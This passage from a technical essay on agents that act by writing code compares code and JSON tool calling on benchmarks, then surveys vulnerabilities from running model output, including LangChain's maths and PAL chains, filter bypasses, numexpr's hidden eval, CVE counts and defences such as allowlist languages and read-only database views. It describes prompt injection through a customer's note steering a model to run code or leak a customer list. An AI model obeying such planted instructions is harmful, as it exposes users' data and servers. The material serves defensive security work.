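To test long context, the researchers added irrelevant function descriptions until the prompt held 128. Average accuracy across the 14 models fell from 83.6% to 81.3% with JSON and rose from 72.6% to 78.1% with code. The researchers present this as a sign that code is robust, but code started from a much lower level and was still less accurate than JSON in the longer prompt. With only 31 questions per condition, neither change is strong evidence.

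Patel and colleagues show that most recent models can write tool calls about as accurately in code as in JSON. They could show little about the benefits of combining calls because their tools returned nothing worth combining.

### Tests in which tools return data

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 323 tasks in a simulated game, music service and meeting planner. The tools in these applications return records and change a database. A typical task is to find every song in a user's favourites that meets some condition and add them to a playlist. An attempt succeeded only if the final database was exactly right. The models tried each task with ordinary tools, then with the same tools plus the option of running Python that called them.

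Every model improved, and the average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most, rising from 42.6% to 62.5%, and Grok 4.5 gained the least, at 3.1 points. The models averaged 15.9 tool calls per task instead of 60.4, counting each program as one call, and 9.9 turns instead of 14.9.

These are the strongest results for code actions on current models, but the tasks favor code. Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 invent the tasks with access to a code tool, and they selected for tasks that require real computation. The models also kept their structured calls throughout, so the results support adding code to structured calls more than replacing them with it.

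In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) replaced plain MCP tool calls with code. Rai fixed the main analysis in advance and ran three open models on 119 tasks in an invented company with 42 tools. Code cut token use by 70% to 90%. The success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron 3 Nano. For Gemma 4 it rose from 86.6% to 89.1%, too small a gain to rule out chance.

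Rai had written a short description of what each tool returns, including the field names. Without these descriptions, Qwen's score barely changed, but Gemma's fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their scores with structured calls. The invoice program has the same weakness, because a model that has to guess at `inv["status"]` often guesses wrong. In a small pilot with Qwen, Rai also planted instructions in tool results. The instructions worked in 14.8% of runs with structured calls and 9.3% with code, a difference that could be chance.

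*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues at Apple, 2026) found that neither code nor structured calls worked better for every model on tasks that involve images and a simulated user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did 7.7 points better with code, and a large Qwen model 6.6. GPT-5.4 did about equally well with both, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. But the structured version included a tool for running code, which probably narrowed the gap.

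### Does familiarity with code explain the gains?

Varda and Pai attribute the success of Code Mode to the fact that models have seen code from millions of real projects, but only a small, artificial set of tool calls that the models' developers made for training. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024.

If familiarity were the main reason models do better with code, code should win even when a task needs only one call. It did for some open models of 2023, most of which probably had little or no training on JSON calls, but the closed models of the time already did well with JSON. Patel and colleagues found the formats almost level on the simplest questions, with code scoring 89.5% against 86.1% for JSON on one set and 76.3% against 76.6% on another. Training on tool calls seems to have removed most of any early advantage code had from familiarity.

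The failures are also hard to reconcile with the claim. GPT-4.1 was trained on an enormous amount of Python, yet it still lost 20 points when it had to use it. In these systems the model writes its program as the text of an argument inside a tool call, where line breaks need special treatment. Patel and colleagues leave the cause of the `\n` errors open, but this unfamiliar format is a plausible one. Rai's results suggest that documentation can matter as much as familiarity, since Nemotron's success with code more than tripled when it was told what the tools returned.

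None of these researchers ran a proper test, which would vary only the training data. On present evidence, familiarity probably explains some of the early results for open models, and the ability to combine calls better explains the later gains, which are largest where there are many calls to combine.

### The tasks that benefit

A program helps most when the steps are known in advance and there is a lot of data. In E-Bench, the largest gains came on tasks that required filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) and collecting complete data (10.1 points), and the smallest on tasks that depended on an exact threshold or limit (7.6 points). The spread is narrow, but other work supports the same conclusion. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models combine groups of tool calls into blocks of code and found consistent gains over separate calls. They consider the method best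 suited to retrieval, filtering, computation and aggregation, where the model doesn't need to intervene between steps.

Structured calls do better than code when each step depends on a judgement about the last. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on ten real MCP servers, using GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1. Code needed fewer tokens and turns for answers of similar quality. It did worse on some tasks that spanned three servers, typically because the model had left a branch out of its program. An agent working step by step could notice and correct that mistake. Step-by-step calls were also sometimes better for reading and summarising open-ended text, such as Wikipedia articles or Reddit threads.

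For some agents the choice hardly matters. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) limited two commercial programming assistants, Claude Code and Codex, to acting through code. According to Patel and colleagues, the assistants' success rates changed by less than three points. Anthropic advises against programmatic calling for a single call or a quick lookup, where writing a program only adds work.

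The invoice job suits a code action because it has 400 records, a fixed rule and 40 near-identical messages. Skipping customers who have had a reminder this week would take one more line of code, if a tool can supply the dates. But if the clerk wanted each reminder to respond to the customer's note, the model would have to read all 40 notes, and the planted instruction would be back in the prompt.

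As with arithmetic, combining tool calls gives no reason to run the program with the framework's own access.

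## How running model output becomes a vulnerability

When a framework runs a model's program with the framework's own access, an outsider may be able to control what the server does. For this to happen, text that an attacker can influence must enter the prompt and affect the model's reply, and the framework must pass that reply to a sink. A sink is a place in a program where data has a dangerous effect, such as a call to `exec`.

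In the invoice example, the attacker's text is the customer's note. The attack would fail if outsiders could not write notes, if the model ignored the instruction, or if the framework showed the model's program to the clerk instead of running it.

Developers usually cannot keep outsiders' text away from an agent whose job is to read it, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction. The remaining place to stop an attack is the sink, the code that runs the model's output. Microsoft (2026) reached the same conclusion about two flaws its researchers found in Semantic Kernel, the company's own agent framework. They write that the model had behaved as designed, and that the vulnerability lay in how the framework and its tools trusted the model's output. They advise developers to treat any tool argument a model can influence as if an attacker had supplied it.

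In SQL injection, an outsider's text also reaches a sink, but the text itself has to contain SQL. With a model in between, the text can be a plain English request, and the harmful code first appears in the model's reply. Liu and colleagues point out that many different prompts can lead a model to write the same code, which makes these attacks hard to stop by inspecting prompts.

### Flaws that need a model and flaws that do not

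AI software also has plenty of ordinary bugs. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to distinguish these from flaws that depend on a model. They call a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" if an attacker can exploit it only through something a large language model (LLM) does.

They distinguish three ways a model can contribute to a vulnerability. It may generate code, a database query or a command that other software then runs, as in LangChain's maths chain. It may choose a tool or fill in the tool's arguments. Or other software may display or parse the model's output unsafely, as in a flaw in vLLM, a program for running models. These categories cover more than running model output as code, and could include the invoice agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

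One contrasting example is CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for working with language models. A specially made model file can run code on the machine that loads it, before the model has produced any text. This happens because the library loads untrusted data in a format that can trigger code, a weakness programmers knew about long before language models. Other ordinary flaws in AI projects let an attacker read or write files through a normal web request.

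An ordinary flaw, such as loading unsafe model files, can be just as harmful as running model output with `exec`. The two need different fixes, and fixing one leaves the other in place.

### The standard case: LangChain's maths chain

Ma and colleagues use CVE-2023-29374, the flaw in `LLMMathChain`, as their example of generated code. *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), an entry in the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, gives the public description in one sentence. In LangChain versions through 0.0.131, the chain "allows prompt injection attacks that can execute arbitrary code" through Python's `exec`. The entry dates from 5 April 2023, about two months after the first public report of the danger, and classifies the flaw as injection and code injection.

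The chain takes all three steps in normal use, so nothing has to malfunction for an attack to succeed.

The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on version 3 of CVSS, the standard scale of severity, and 9.3 on version 4. The scores are based on the assumptions that an attacker can reach the software over a network, needs no account or help from another user, and faces no special obstacle. A successful attacker can read data, change it and shut the service down.

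These assumptions fit a public website built on the chain, not a developer trying it alone on a laptop, so the 9.8 score applies to an exposed use of the library.

### Liu and colleagues' search for such flaws

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic search for flaws of this kind. They examined versions from 2023 and early 2024, so their results reflect early practice.

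LLMSmith, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, reads a framework's source code without running it. It looks for chains of function calls that lead from a function developers use, such as the one that creates a data-table agent, to a dangerous one such as `exec`. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, and the researchers confirmed that 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. The chains averaged six calls or fewer in every framework, which the researchers take as a sign that the flaws are simple.

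Many chains led to the same underlying problem, leaving 20 distinct vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17, and the researchers obtained 13 CVEs, six of which scored 9.8.

All but one of the frameworks had at least one vulnerability. The exception was Auto-GPT, which ran the model's Python in a Docker container, an environment with its own files and restricted access to the host. Even that setup had needed a fix, because other researchers had already found a way for code to escape the container.

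An attacker could trigger 17 of the flaws through a prompt. Triggering the other three required a file that the framework loads or a direct request to its API, so by Ma and colleagues' test they are ordinary bugs in AI software.

The researchers then tested 51 working apps on the public internet. They successfully attacked 17, 16 by remote code execution and one by SQL injection. In 14 cases, they could have taken full control of the server.

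The one-third figure depends on how the researchers chose the apps. They found 24 of them by starting from GitHub projects that used any of six functions they already knew to be vulnerable. They found the other 27 through keyword searches of app marketplaces, without seeing any source code at first. The success rate was 58.3% in the GitHub group and 11.1% in the marketplace group.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to being able to read an app's code. How the apps were selected probably explains a good part of it too, because every app in the GitHub group contained a vulnerable function, while nine of the 27 marketplace apps could not run code at all.

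Of the 34 apps that withstood the tests, 13 were broken in some way and 10 could not run code. Only two had a protective design, which was to run the model's Python in the visitor's own browser instead of on the server.

### Counts from the public databases

Two later studies began with published vulnerabilities in AI software and asked how many involved a model's output.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected vulnerability reports for 567 popular open-source projects used to build, run or connect language models. They drew on vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They discarded reports from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Two researchers sorted the remaining reports by cause, and a third settled their disagreements.

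Wang and colleagues examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects, of which 431 (81.5%) were traditional flaws such as weak access control. They class the other 98 as specific to language models, but more than half of those involve unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates or datasets, which usually needs no model output. In 24 of the 98, software failed to check what a model had generated. Eleven of these 24 allowed code or command injection, five allowed SQL injection, four let attackers manipulate files, three let them inject scripts into web pages, and one let them make a server send requests on their behalf.

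Ma and colleagues used a larger collection and a stricter test. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components for which huntr accepts reports, and found 2,888 distinct ones. Five security researchers independently classified each one by tracing how an attacker's input reached the dangerous operation, then discussed their disagreements. They set aside 2,772 as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were flaws in language-model software that an attacker could exploit without a model. Exploiting the other 41 required a model.

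Generated code or expressions accounted for 20 of the 41 cases. Generated database queries accounted for seven, and the choice of tools or their arguments for another seven. Unsafe display of model output accounted for four, and unsafe parsing for three.

| Study | Vulnerabilities examined or found | Needed a model's output | Of those, generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 17 | 16 |
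| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 | 11 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 | 41 | 20 |

Liu and colleagues looked specifically for code execution, which is why the proportion in their row is high. In each of the other two studies, running generated code accounts for about half of the reported flaws that depend on model output. These two studies are not independent, because both draw heavily on huntr and the same public databases, so adding the 24 and the 41 together could count some flaws twice.

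The share is 4.5% of all vulnerabilities for Wang and colleagues and 1.4% for Ma and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from what each team counted as AI software. Huntr's list also includes general computing libraries, which contribute many vulnerabilities unrelated to language models.

These flaws tend to be severe. In Ma and colleagues' set, 21 of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical, the highest band of CVSS. This is partly because a flaw that lets a stranger take control of a server scores near the top of the scale almost automatically, and about half of these flaws involve running generated code.

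### What reported flaws say about prevalence

A CVE record means that someone found a flaw in a named product and reported it, and that someone else agreed to list it. These records are good evidence that the problem is real and that separate teams of developers made the same mistake, but they can't be used to estimate what fraction of agents in use today have the flaw.

A CVE usually describes a product that other people install. If a company builds an invoice agent for its own clerks, then discovers that the agent runs model output as code and fixes the flaw, it has little reason to request a CVE number. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out flaws that vendors never disclosed.

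Bounties also influence where people look for vulnerabilities. Of Wang and colleagues' 529 vulnerabilities, 348 came from huntr, and projects that attract no bounty probably get less attention. Ma and colleagues studied only components on huntr's list, which has a similar effect. They also left out unclear cases, so their count of 41 is probably too low even for the projects they covered.

The count also depends on how people divide up the flaws. Liu and colleagues list three LangChain functions that create data-table agents as three vulnerabilities, but all three share one CVE. A single CVE can also affect one hobby project or thousands of servers.

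Finally, somebody has to decide whether a report describes a flaw. Smolagents is a Hugging Face library whose agents act by writing Python. On huntr, a June 2025 report of code execution through a Python tool in smolagents is labelled "not applicable". The security company Snyk lists another smolagents flaw in its database even though the bounty programme rejected the report as out of scope. Anyone counting smolagents flaws would get different totals from the two sites.

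A random sample of agents in use would give a better estimate. The closest these studies come is a survey by Wang and colleagues of 63,243 AI services on the public internet, which found that 45.6% were running software with at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three projects account for over 90% of the affected services. The survey shows that many people run outdated AI software, but the 45.6% covers flaws of every kind and doesn't isolate the services that run model output as code.

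### Defect or intended function

LangChain's developers built `PALChain` and the data-table agents to run the model's Python, so it isn't obvious that running it is a defect. A patch that stopped these components from running the model's code would make them useless. The developer who installs one decides who can send it questions and which account it runs under.

*CVE-2025-1497* (2025), published by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes a flaw in PlotAI, a library that has a model write code for charts. Through version 0.0.6, PlotAI ran the model's code without checking it, so an attacker could run arbitrary Python. The vendor disabled the line that runs this code by commenting it out, and does not plan a patch. Anyone who wants to use PlotAI has to restore the line and accept the risk.

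The case for calling code execution a defect is strongest for `LLMMathChain`, which was named and designed for arithmetic. A developer who added it to a website would reasonably expect it to return a number, and might never learn that visitors could use it to run commands. LangChain also kept the arithmetic when it later dropped `exec`.

The data-table agents are harder to judge, because Python is useful for flexible analysis. The argument that these agents are meant to run code justifies running it, but not letting that code inherit the server's access. On this view, the inherited access, or ambient authority, is the defect.

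That division also fits Microsoft's account of the fault as architectural. It would not satisfy a maintainer who has to ship next week, because separating the code from the server's access requires building or renting a sandbox.

Ma and colleagues produced some indirect evidence of how hard it is to remove the flaw without losing the function. They ran automatic repair tools on the 116 vulnerabilities in their collection, using 20 combinations of tool and model, and tested each patch for security and normal behaviour. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that needed a model, a rate 10.8 percentage points lower than for the flaws that didn't. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones would probably do better.

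Depending on the tool, 27% to 44% of failed repairs kept the software working but left some form of the attack open, and 11% to 25% blocked the attack but broke normal use.

In one case, LlamaIndex, another agent framework, ran SQL written by a model. The repair tool added a filter for dangerous keywords, but the filter rejected harmless queries that contained one of those words in a name. LlamaIndex's developers had instead configured the database engine to block the dangerous operations. Their fix worked at the sink and still allowed any query that only read data.

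Generated code was one of the easier categories for the repair tools. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because a call to `exec` or `eval` is easy to locate. But the test measures whether a patch blocks known attacks, so a patch that passes may still leave others open.

### LangChain's separate package

In July 2023, LangChain announced that it had moved every component that had raised a CVE into a new package, `langchain_experimental`. In the post, titled "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`", it pointed users to instructions for updating their code and explained that a model might produce output that deletes files, either through an ordinary mistake or because of prompt injection.

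After the move, developers imported these components from a different package, but the components still ran model output. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), `PALChain` received another CVE in its new package in October 2023 because an attacker could bypass an earlier fix.

The move still had some value. Developers who installed only the main package no longer got the risky components, and the word "experimental" gave others some indication of what they were installing. But the move also affected what people would report. The rules for LangChain's later bounty programme listed `langchain-experimental` as out of scope, and LangChain asked researchers to learn the difference between a security vulnerability and "developer responsibility" before submitting reports. A drop in reports after such a change would be weak evidence that the software had become safer.

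### Warnings and opt-in flags

The next step was `allow_dangerous_code`, the opt-in setting for the data-table agents. By 2024, the lack of an opt-in could itself count as a vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database records in *CVE-2024-38459* that `langchain_experimental` before version 0.0.61 gave access to a Python interpreter "without an opt-in step". The fix required developers to opt in but left the interpreter just as powerful.

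A flag of this kind takes very little work to build, and it keeps the feature for people who need it, such as an analyst working alone on a trusted table. Developers who never read the documentation still notice it, because the program stops with an error until they make a choice. A setting with "dangerous" in its name is also easy for a colleague or a security team to find by searching the code.

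The main objection is that the person who turns on the flag may not be the person who bears the risk. Langflow is a tool for building agents on top of libraries such as LangChain. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966*, its component for answering questions about CSV files had `allow_dangerous_code=True` hardcoded. Everyone who used the component got an agent with a Python interpreter without choosing to, and an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on their servers. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 9.8 in its *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) and lists version 1.8.0 as the fix, about two years after the flag was introduced.

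Once a flag is on, it also does nothing to limit the code. The developer has consented, but an attacker has the same access as before. When the feature does not work without the flag, as with PlotAI's missing line, users learn to treat the warning as another installation step.

Warnings are more useful when they tell developers what to do instead. Hugging Face added checks to smolagents that block dangerous functions while the model's Python runs, but still warned that running Python locally is "NEVER 100% safe". For agents in real use, it recommended running the code in Docker or in E2B, a remote sandbox service.

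There is little evidence on whether warnings change behaviour. Liu and colleagues report that LangChain, LlamaIndex and the app-hosting service Streamlit all began to caution users after the team disclosed its findings. But several Hugging Face projects had used LangChain's data-table agents despite an earlier warning in the documentation. Langflow's developers bypassed a flag by turning it on, and they must have seen it because they had to write its name to do so. Both cases suggest that warnings work least well when somebody builds a product for others on a component meant for experiments.

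### Where security policies draw the line in 2026

Under the rules of its disclosure programme as of December 2026, LangChain does not treat prompt injection or harmful model output as a vulnerability by itself. Its reason is that a framework is not designed to stop people from manipulating a model. LangChain accepts a report involving prompt injection only when the injection is used to exploit "an actual vulnerability in a framework's code".

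It also rejects reports that depend on a developer having relaxed a secure default. It considers running code, settings or integrations that a developer supplied to be "expected behavior". Deprecated features, examples and demos are out of scope. Some LangChain projects have a separate file listing the risks their maintainers have already accepted.

Under these rules, `LLMMathChain` would seem to have qualified as a vulnerability in early 2023, because it passed model output to `exec` by default. A report about it today would fail because LangChain has deprecated the chain. A data-table agent with `allow_dangerous_code` switched on would not qualify, since the developer chose the setting. The CVE for Langflow is consistent with this, because it names Langflow, which turned the flag on for its users, and not LangChain, which supplied the interpreter.

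People could still disagree about what counts as an "actual vulnerability" under the rules. Microsoft treated an unsafe path from a model's tool argument to `eval` in Semantic Kernel as a flaw in the framework, issued a fix and told users to upgrade. It would probably also count as a framework vulnerability under LangChain's wording, because the unsafe path was part of the default configuration.

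The programme's page shows 190 reports received and 25 accepted. It doesn't break down the other 165, so outsiders can't tell how many were about prompt injection. LangChain also rejects duplicates and AI-written reports that lack a working demonstration, and these may well make up a large share.

LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use any access it has in any way its permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, for example, they should expect the model to delete data. The policy recommends that they give the agent read-only passwords where possible, restrict it to the files it needs and consider running it in a container.

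The advice is sound, but it leaves the developer to implement it. If the company with the invoice agent turned on a dangerous-code setting and a customer's note then led the model to read the database password, LangChain would attribute this to the company's configuration, not to a vulnerability in the framework. The incident would probably never appear in a CVE database.

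## Code filters and restricted expression languages

Developers can try to catch dangerous model-written code before it runs. `PALChain`, LangChain's version of the PAL method, uses a filter that searches the model's Python for forbidden operations. Developers can instead replace Python with a much smaller language that cannot express dangerous operations.

Code filters and restricted expression languages both go by names like "safe eval". A filter like `PALChain`'s is a denylist, which blocks specific operations and permits everything else. A restricted language, also called a domain-specific language (DSL), is instead an allowlist, so any operation it doesn't explicitly permit is an error.

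### PALChain's filter

`PALChain` originally ran whatever code the model wrote. GitLab's July 2023 advisory, *CVE-2023-36258*, describes how an attacker could run arbitrary code through the chain's use of `exec`. It gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists every LangChain version before 0.0.247 as affected. LangChain responded by adding checks on the model's reply before it reaches the interpreter.

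The checks work on the program's syntax tree, which a parser builds from the source text, with a node for each element, such as a definition, call or name. In LangChain's published source code, the filter first parses the reply and rejects it if it isn't valid Python. For maths questions, it also rejects a reply that doesn't define a function called `solution`. By default, it rejects any `import` statement too. It then visits every node and rejects the program if it finds a call to a function whose name is on a forbidden list. A program that passes goes to the interpreter with a ten-second time limit.

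On 1 September 2023, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told LangChain about a way past the filter. Its list of blocked names contained only `system`, `exec`, `execfile` and `eval`, and `execfile` had not existed in Python since version 3 came out in 2008. The filter also did not cover Python's other way to load a module besides the `import` statement. On 2 September, LangChain put a warning on the package's download page, and it later added more names to the list.

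This flaw is tracked as CVE-2023-44467. In its entry, GitLab links to LangChain's change but also states that no solution is available, so anyone relying on the entry might think LangChain had never responded.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) describes a second bypass, which used eight special attributes (functions or data attached to an object) that the filter's longer list did not prohibit. LangChain released a fix in version 0.0.52 of its experimental package. According to GitLab, that fix was also incomplete, and in June 2024 LangChain's developers added the opt-in step described earlier.

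The published list has six function names and nine attribute names. In a note beside it, LangChain's developers warn that these guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a sandbox. LangChain's *pal_chain* documentation page describes the chain as "vulnerable to arbitrary code execution".

### Why nobody can know that the list is complete

A running Python program can inspect an object's class and functions, and it can look things up by names it builds as it runs. Debuggers and testing tools depend on these features. But they also let a program reach a function whose name never appears in the source text, so a filter that searches for the name will miss it.

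The blocklist also has to cover code its author did not write. Every object the program can reach has its own attributes, installed libraries add more, and a new version of Python may add others. Tests can show only that a list blocks the attacks someone has thought of, so after each fix LangChain's developers did not know whether other attacks would still work.

No algorithm can decide, for every program in a language as expressive as Python, whether the program will ever perform a given operation. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish. A filter must therefore let some harmful programs through or reject some harmless ones. `PALChain`'s filter did both. Its ban on imports would have rejected the program that LangChain used to demonstrate its maths chain, because that program began with `import math`.

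The filter still has some value. It probably stops clumsy attacks and some accidents, and it costs almost nothing to run.

### From a denylist to an allowlist in Semantic Kernel

Microsoft researchers found the same weakness in Semantic Kernel in 2026. In their example, a model searching for hotels supplied a city name. The framework pasted the name into a one-line Python function that compared it with each hotel's city, then passed the function to `eval`.

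The framework's developers had seen the danger and added a filter that accepted only a single function expression and rejected a list of dangerous names. They also ran the code without Python's built-in functions. The researchers bypassed all of these protections. The list omitted several dangerous names, and their attack didn't need the built-in functions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9. Microsoft's researchers call denylists "inherently fragile" in dynamic languages like Python.

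The fix, in version 1.39.4, relies mainly on allowlists. A filter may now contain comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literal values such as numbers, and calls to approved functions. The only standalone name it may use is the filter's parameter, which stands for the record being tested. The developers also kept a denylist of dangerous attributes as an extra layer of protection.

These rules leave a small language that looks like Python. Mistakes in the rules also tend to come to light more safely. If the developers forget to approve a harmless construct, somebody's search fails and they hear about it, whereas a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

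This search did not need even the small expression language. The model supplied only a city, so ordinary code could have compared that value with each record without evaluating any text, which would have been equivalent to a parameterised query.

### A language that can only do arithmetic

Four rules are enough to define a language for sums:

```text
expression = term   | expression "+" term | expression "-" term
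term       = factor | term "*" factor     | term "/" factor
factor     = number | "(" expression ")"
number     = digits | digits "." digits
```

The vertical bar means "or", and "digits" stands for one or more of the characters 0 to 9. A parser for this language rejects any text that the rules cannot produce.

Suppose the company charges 8% a year on late payments, and a customer owes 1,200 and 300 pounds. The model writes `(1200 + 300) * 0.08`, and the parser turns it into a tree:

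```text
        *
       / \
      +   0.08
     / \
 1200   300
```

A short function can then calculate the answer without calling `eval`:

```python
def value(node):
    if node.kind == "number":
        return node.number
    left = value(node.left)
    right = value(node.right)
    if node.kind == "+": return left + right
    if node.kind == "-": return left - right
    if node.kind == "*": return left * right
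    if node.kind == "/": return left / right
    raise ValueError("unknown operation")
```

The function starts at the multiplication and evaluates each branch. It adds 1200 and 300 on the left to get 1500, and reads 0.08 on the right. It then multiplies the two values and returns 120.

No expression in this language can name a file, because the grammar has no letters or quotation marks. The parser would reject a call to `open` at the first letter. The function `value` is a second safeguard because it does only arithmetic. A number returns itself, and an operator whose branches both return numbers returns a number or stops with an error if it has to divide by zero. Applying these rules from the bottom of the tree upward shows that every expression ends in a number or an error.

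No matter who influenced the text, the sum cannot read a password. An injected instruction can still make the model write the wrong sum, which could be expensive if the company bills someone for it.

An attacker could also exhaust the server's time or memory with very long or deeply nested expressions, so the parser needs a length limit. With only these four operators, a short expression can't do much damage. The product of two whole numbers never has more digits than the two numbers together, so results cannot grow much longer than the text that produced them.

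Allowing powers removes that protection, and LangChain's maths chain needed them for its own example, 13 to the power .3432. The documentation of simpleeval, a Python library for evaluating small expressions, shows how quickly the computing time grows. In Python, `**` means "to the power of". On the developer's computer, `9**9**5` finished almost instantly, while `9**9**6`, a number with about half a million digits, took over 30 seconds. `9**9**7` would run for hours or until the memory ran out. By default, simpleeval does not calculate a power if an input is above 4,000,000.

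Another solution is to do all arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which use a fixed amount of memory. A power that is too large then causes an immediate error.

### numexpr and CVE-2023-39631

LangChain seemed to adopt a language of this kind when it replaced `exec` in its maths chain (the flaw in CVE-2023-29374) with numexpr, a library for fast calculations on arrays of numbers. NumExpr's user guide lists operators for arithmetic, comparison and logic, and functions such as `sqrt`, `log` and `sum`. None of these can open a file or start a program, so an attacker should have been able to run only calculations.

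Numexpr got its own advisory on 1 September 2023. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes how a remote attacker could execute arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's `evaluate` function. Its severity score was 9.8, the same as the `exec` flaw's.

NumExpr's *Release Notes* give the explanation under version 2.8.5: "NumExpr calls eval on the inputs." The library used Python itself to read formulas, passing the text to `eval` along with stand-in objects for the variables. Adding two stand-ins recorded the addition instead of performing it, and NumExpr then compiled the recorded steps into its own fast instructions.

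Using Python to evaluate formulas saved numexpr's developers from writing a parser, and it does no harm when scientists type their own formulas. But Python evaluated the text before any of numexpr's own limits applied, so an attacker could write Python instead of the small formula language described in the user guide.

The library's developers had apparently not expected untrusted users to supply formulas. They added protection in version 2.8.5 because "numerous projects seem to be using NumExpr for parsing user inputs". Since that version, numexpr has checked each formula against a pattern before evaluating it. It rejects formulas that contain double underscores, colons, semicolons or any attributes other than those for the real and imaginary parts of a number.

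The fix kept the call to `eval` and put a denylist in front of it. This denylist is considerably stronger than `PALChain`'s because it bans almost all attributes, not just the ones known to be dangerous. At first it also rejected legitimate input, including variable names with double underscores, which pandas sometimes uses, and some numbers in scientific notation. The next two releases loosened the rules to allow these, and 2.8.6 added a setting that turns the check off.

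LangChain made numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308, so installing LangChain no longer installed numexpr. This did not change how numexpr reads a formula, so anyone who added it back still needed numexpr 2.8.5 or later. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) lists every LangChain release before 0.0.308 as affected, including early ones in which the maths chain still used `exec`, because the record has no starting version for the flaw.

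LangChain plans to remove the old maths chain in version 2.0.0. The calculator it suggests instead also uses numexpr. By default, numexpr takes the values of variables from the function that called it, so a formula could use the calling program's data. To prevent this, LangChain's calculator passes an empty set of global variables and supplies only the constants pi and e.

### Evaluators that gave away too much

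Other expression libraries have failed for reasons unrelated to `eval`. The JavaScript library expr-eval was designed as a safer alternative to JavaScript's `eval`, and more than 250 packages depend on it, including a JavaScript implementation of LangChain. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) explains that an attacker could add functions to the names available to an expression, then use those functions to run commands on the server. The patch permits only functions on an allowlist, and developers must register any custom functions.

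In simpleeval, the problem was the objects that developers passed in. A developer might, for example, let expressions refer to a `customer` object so that they can use its balance. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-132* (2026) describes how, before version 1.0.5, an expression could reach any Python module stored among such an object's attributes. It also describes how an expression could pass a dangerous function to a safe one that would call it.

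How restricted a language is therefore depends on its implementation, including everything the developer makes available to it. The arithmetic function above is safe partly because it receives only numbers. A developer who adds variables can keep most of that safety by passing in plain values, such as a balance of 1,500, instead of the customer object that contains the balance.

### Filters and queries for the invoice job

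The clerk's rule fits easily into a small filter language. It needs a fixed list of field names, numbers and short pieces of text, the usual comparisons, and the words `and`, `or` and `not`. The model writes one line:

```text
status = "unpaid" and amount > 1000
```

The developer's code applies this filter to each invoice, looks up the customers on the matching invoices and sends each one a standard reminder. A planted instruction might still lead the model to write a different filter, so that the wrong customers get reminders. But it could not use this tool to send the customer list to a stranger, because a filter cannot specify a recipient.

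The filter works on only one kind of record at a time. To match invoices with customers, a developer could let the model write a database query. SQL handles this well, and models are trained on a lot of it, but it is a large language that can also change and delete data. In the security notices it added to its experimental chains, LangChain warned that a chain that generates SQL may attempt to delete a table or insert records "if appropriately prompted", and recommended limiting the permissions of the account that the chain uses.

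Searching the query for dangerous words has the weaknesses of any denylist, and in Ma and colleagues' LlamaIndex example it also blocked harmless queries. Database engines already have a permission system that works as an allowlist. The company's database administrator could set it up like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW unpaid_invoices AS
SELECT i.number, i.amount, i.customer_id, c.email
FROM invoices i JOIN customers c ON c.id = i.customer_id
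WHERE i.status = 'unpaid';

GRANT SELECT ON unpaid_invoices TO invoice_agent;
```

A view is a saved query that other queries can treat as a table. The framework logs in to the database as `invoice_agent`, an account that can only read this view. The model can write a query for the addresses and invoice numbers where the amount is above 1,000. The database rejects any query that would delete a table or read the customers' notes, however it is worded. Because the view leaves out the notes, it also keeps the planted instruction from reaching the model.

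An attacker who influenced the query some other way could still read the address of everyone with an unpaid invoice. A badly written or malicious query could also slow the database down, so the account needs a time limit on its queries. Some database engines have functions that do more than read tables, and the administrator has to block the account from using those too.

| Step in the invoice job | Arithmetic | Filter | Read-only SQL |
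|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a late charge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Select unpaid invoices above 1,000 pounds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find each customer's address | No | No | Yes |
| Skip customers reminded this week | No | If the invoice records the date | If the view includes the date |
| Send the emails | No | No | No |

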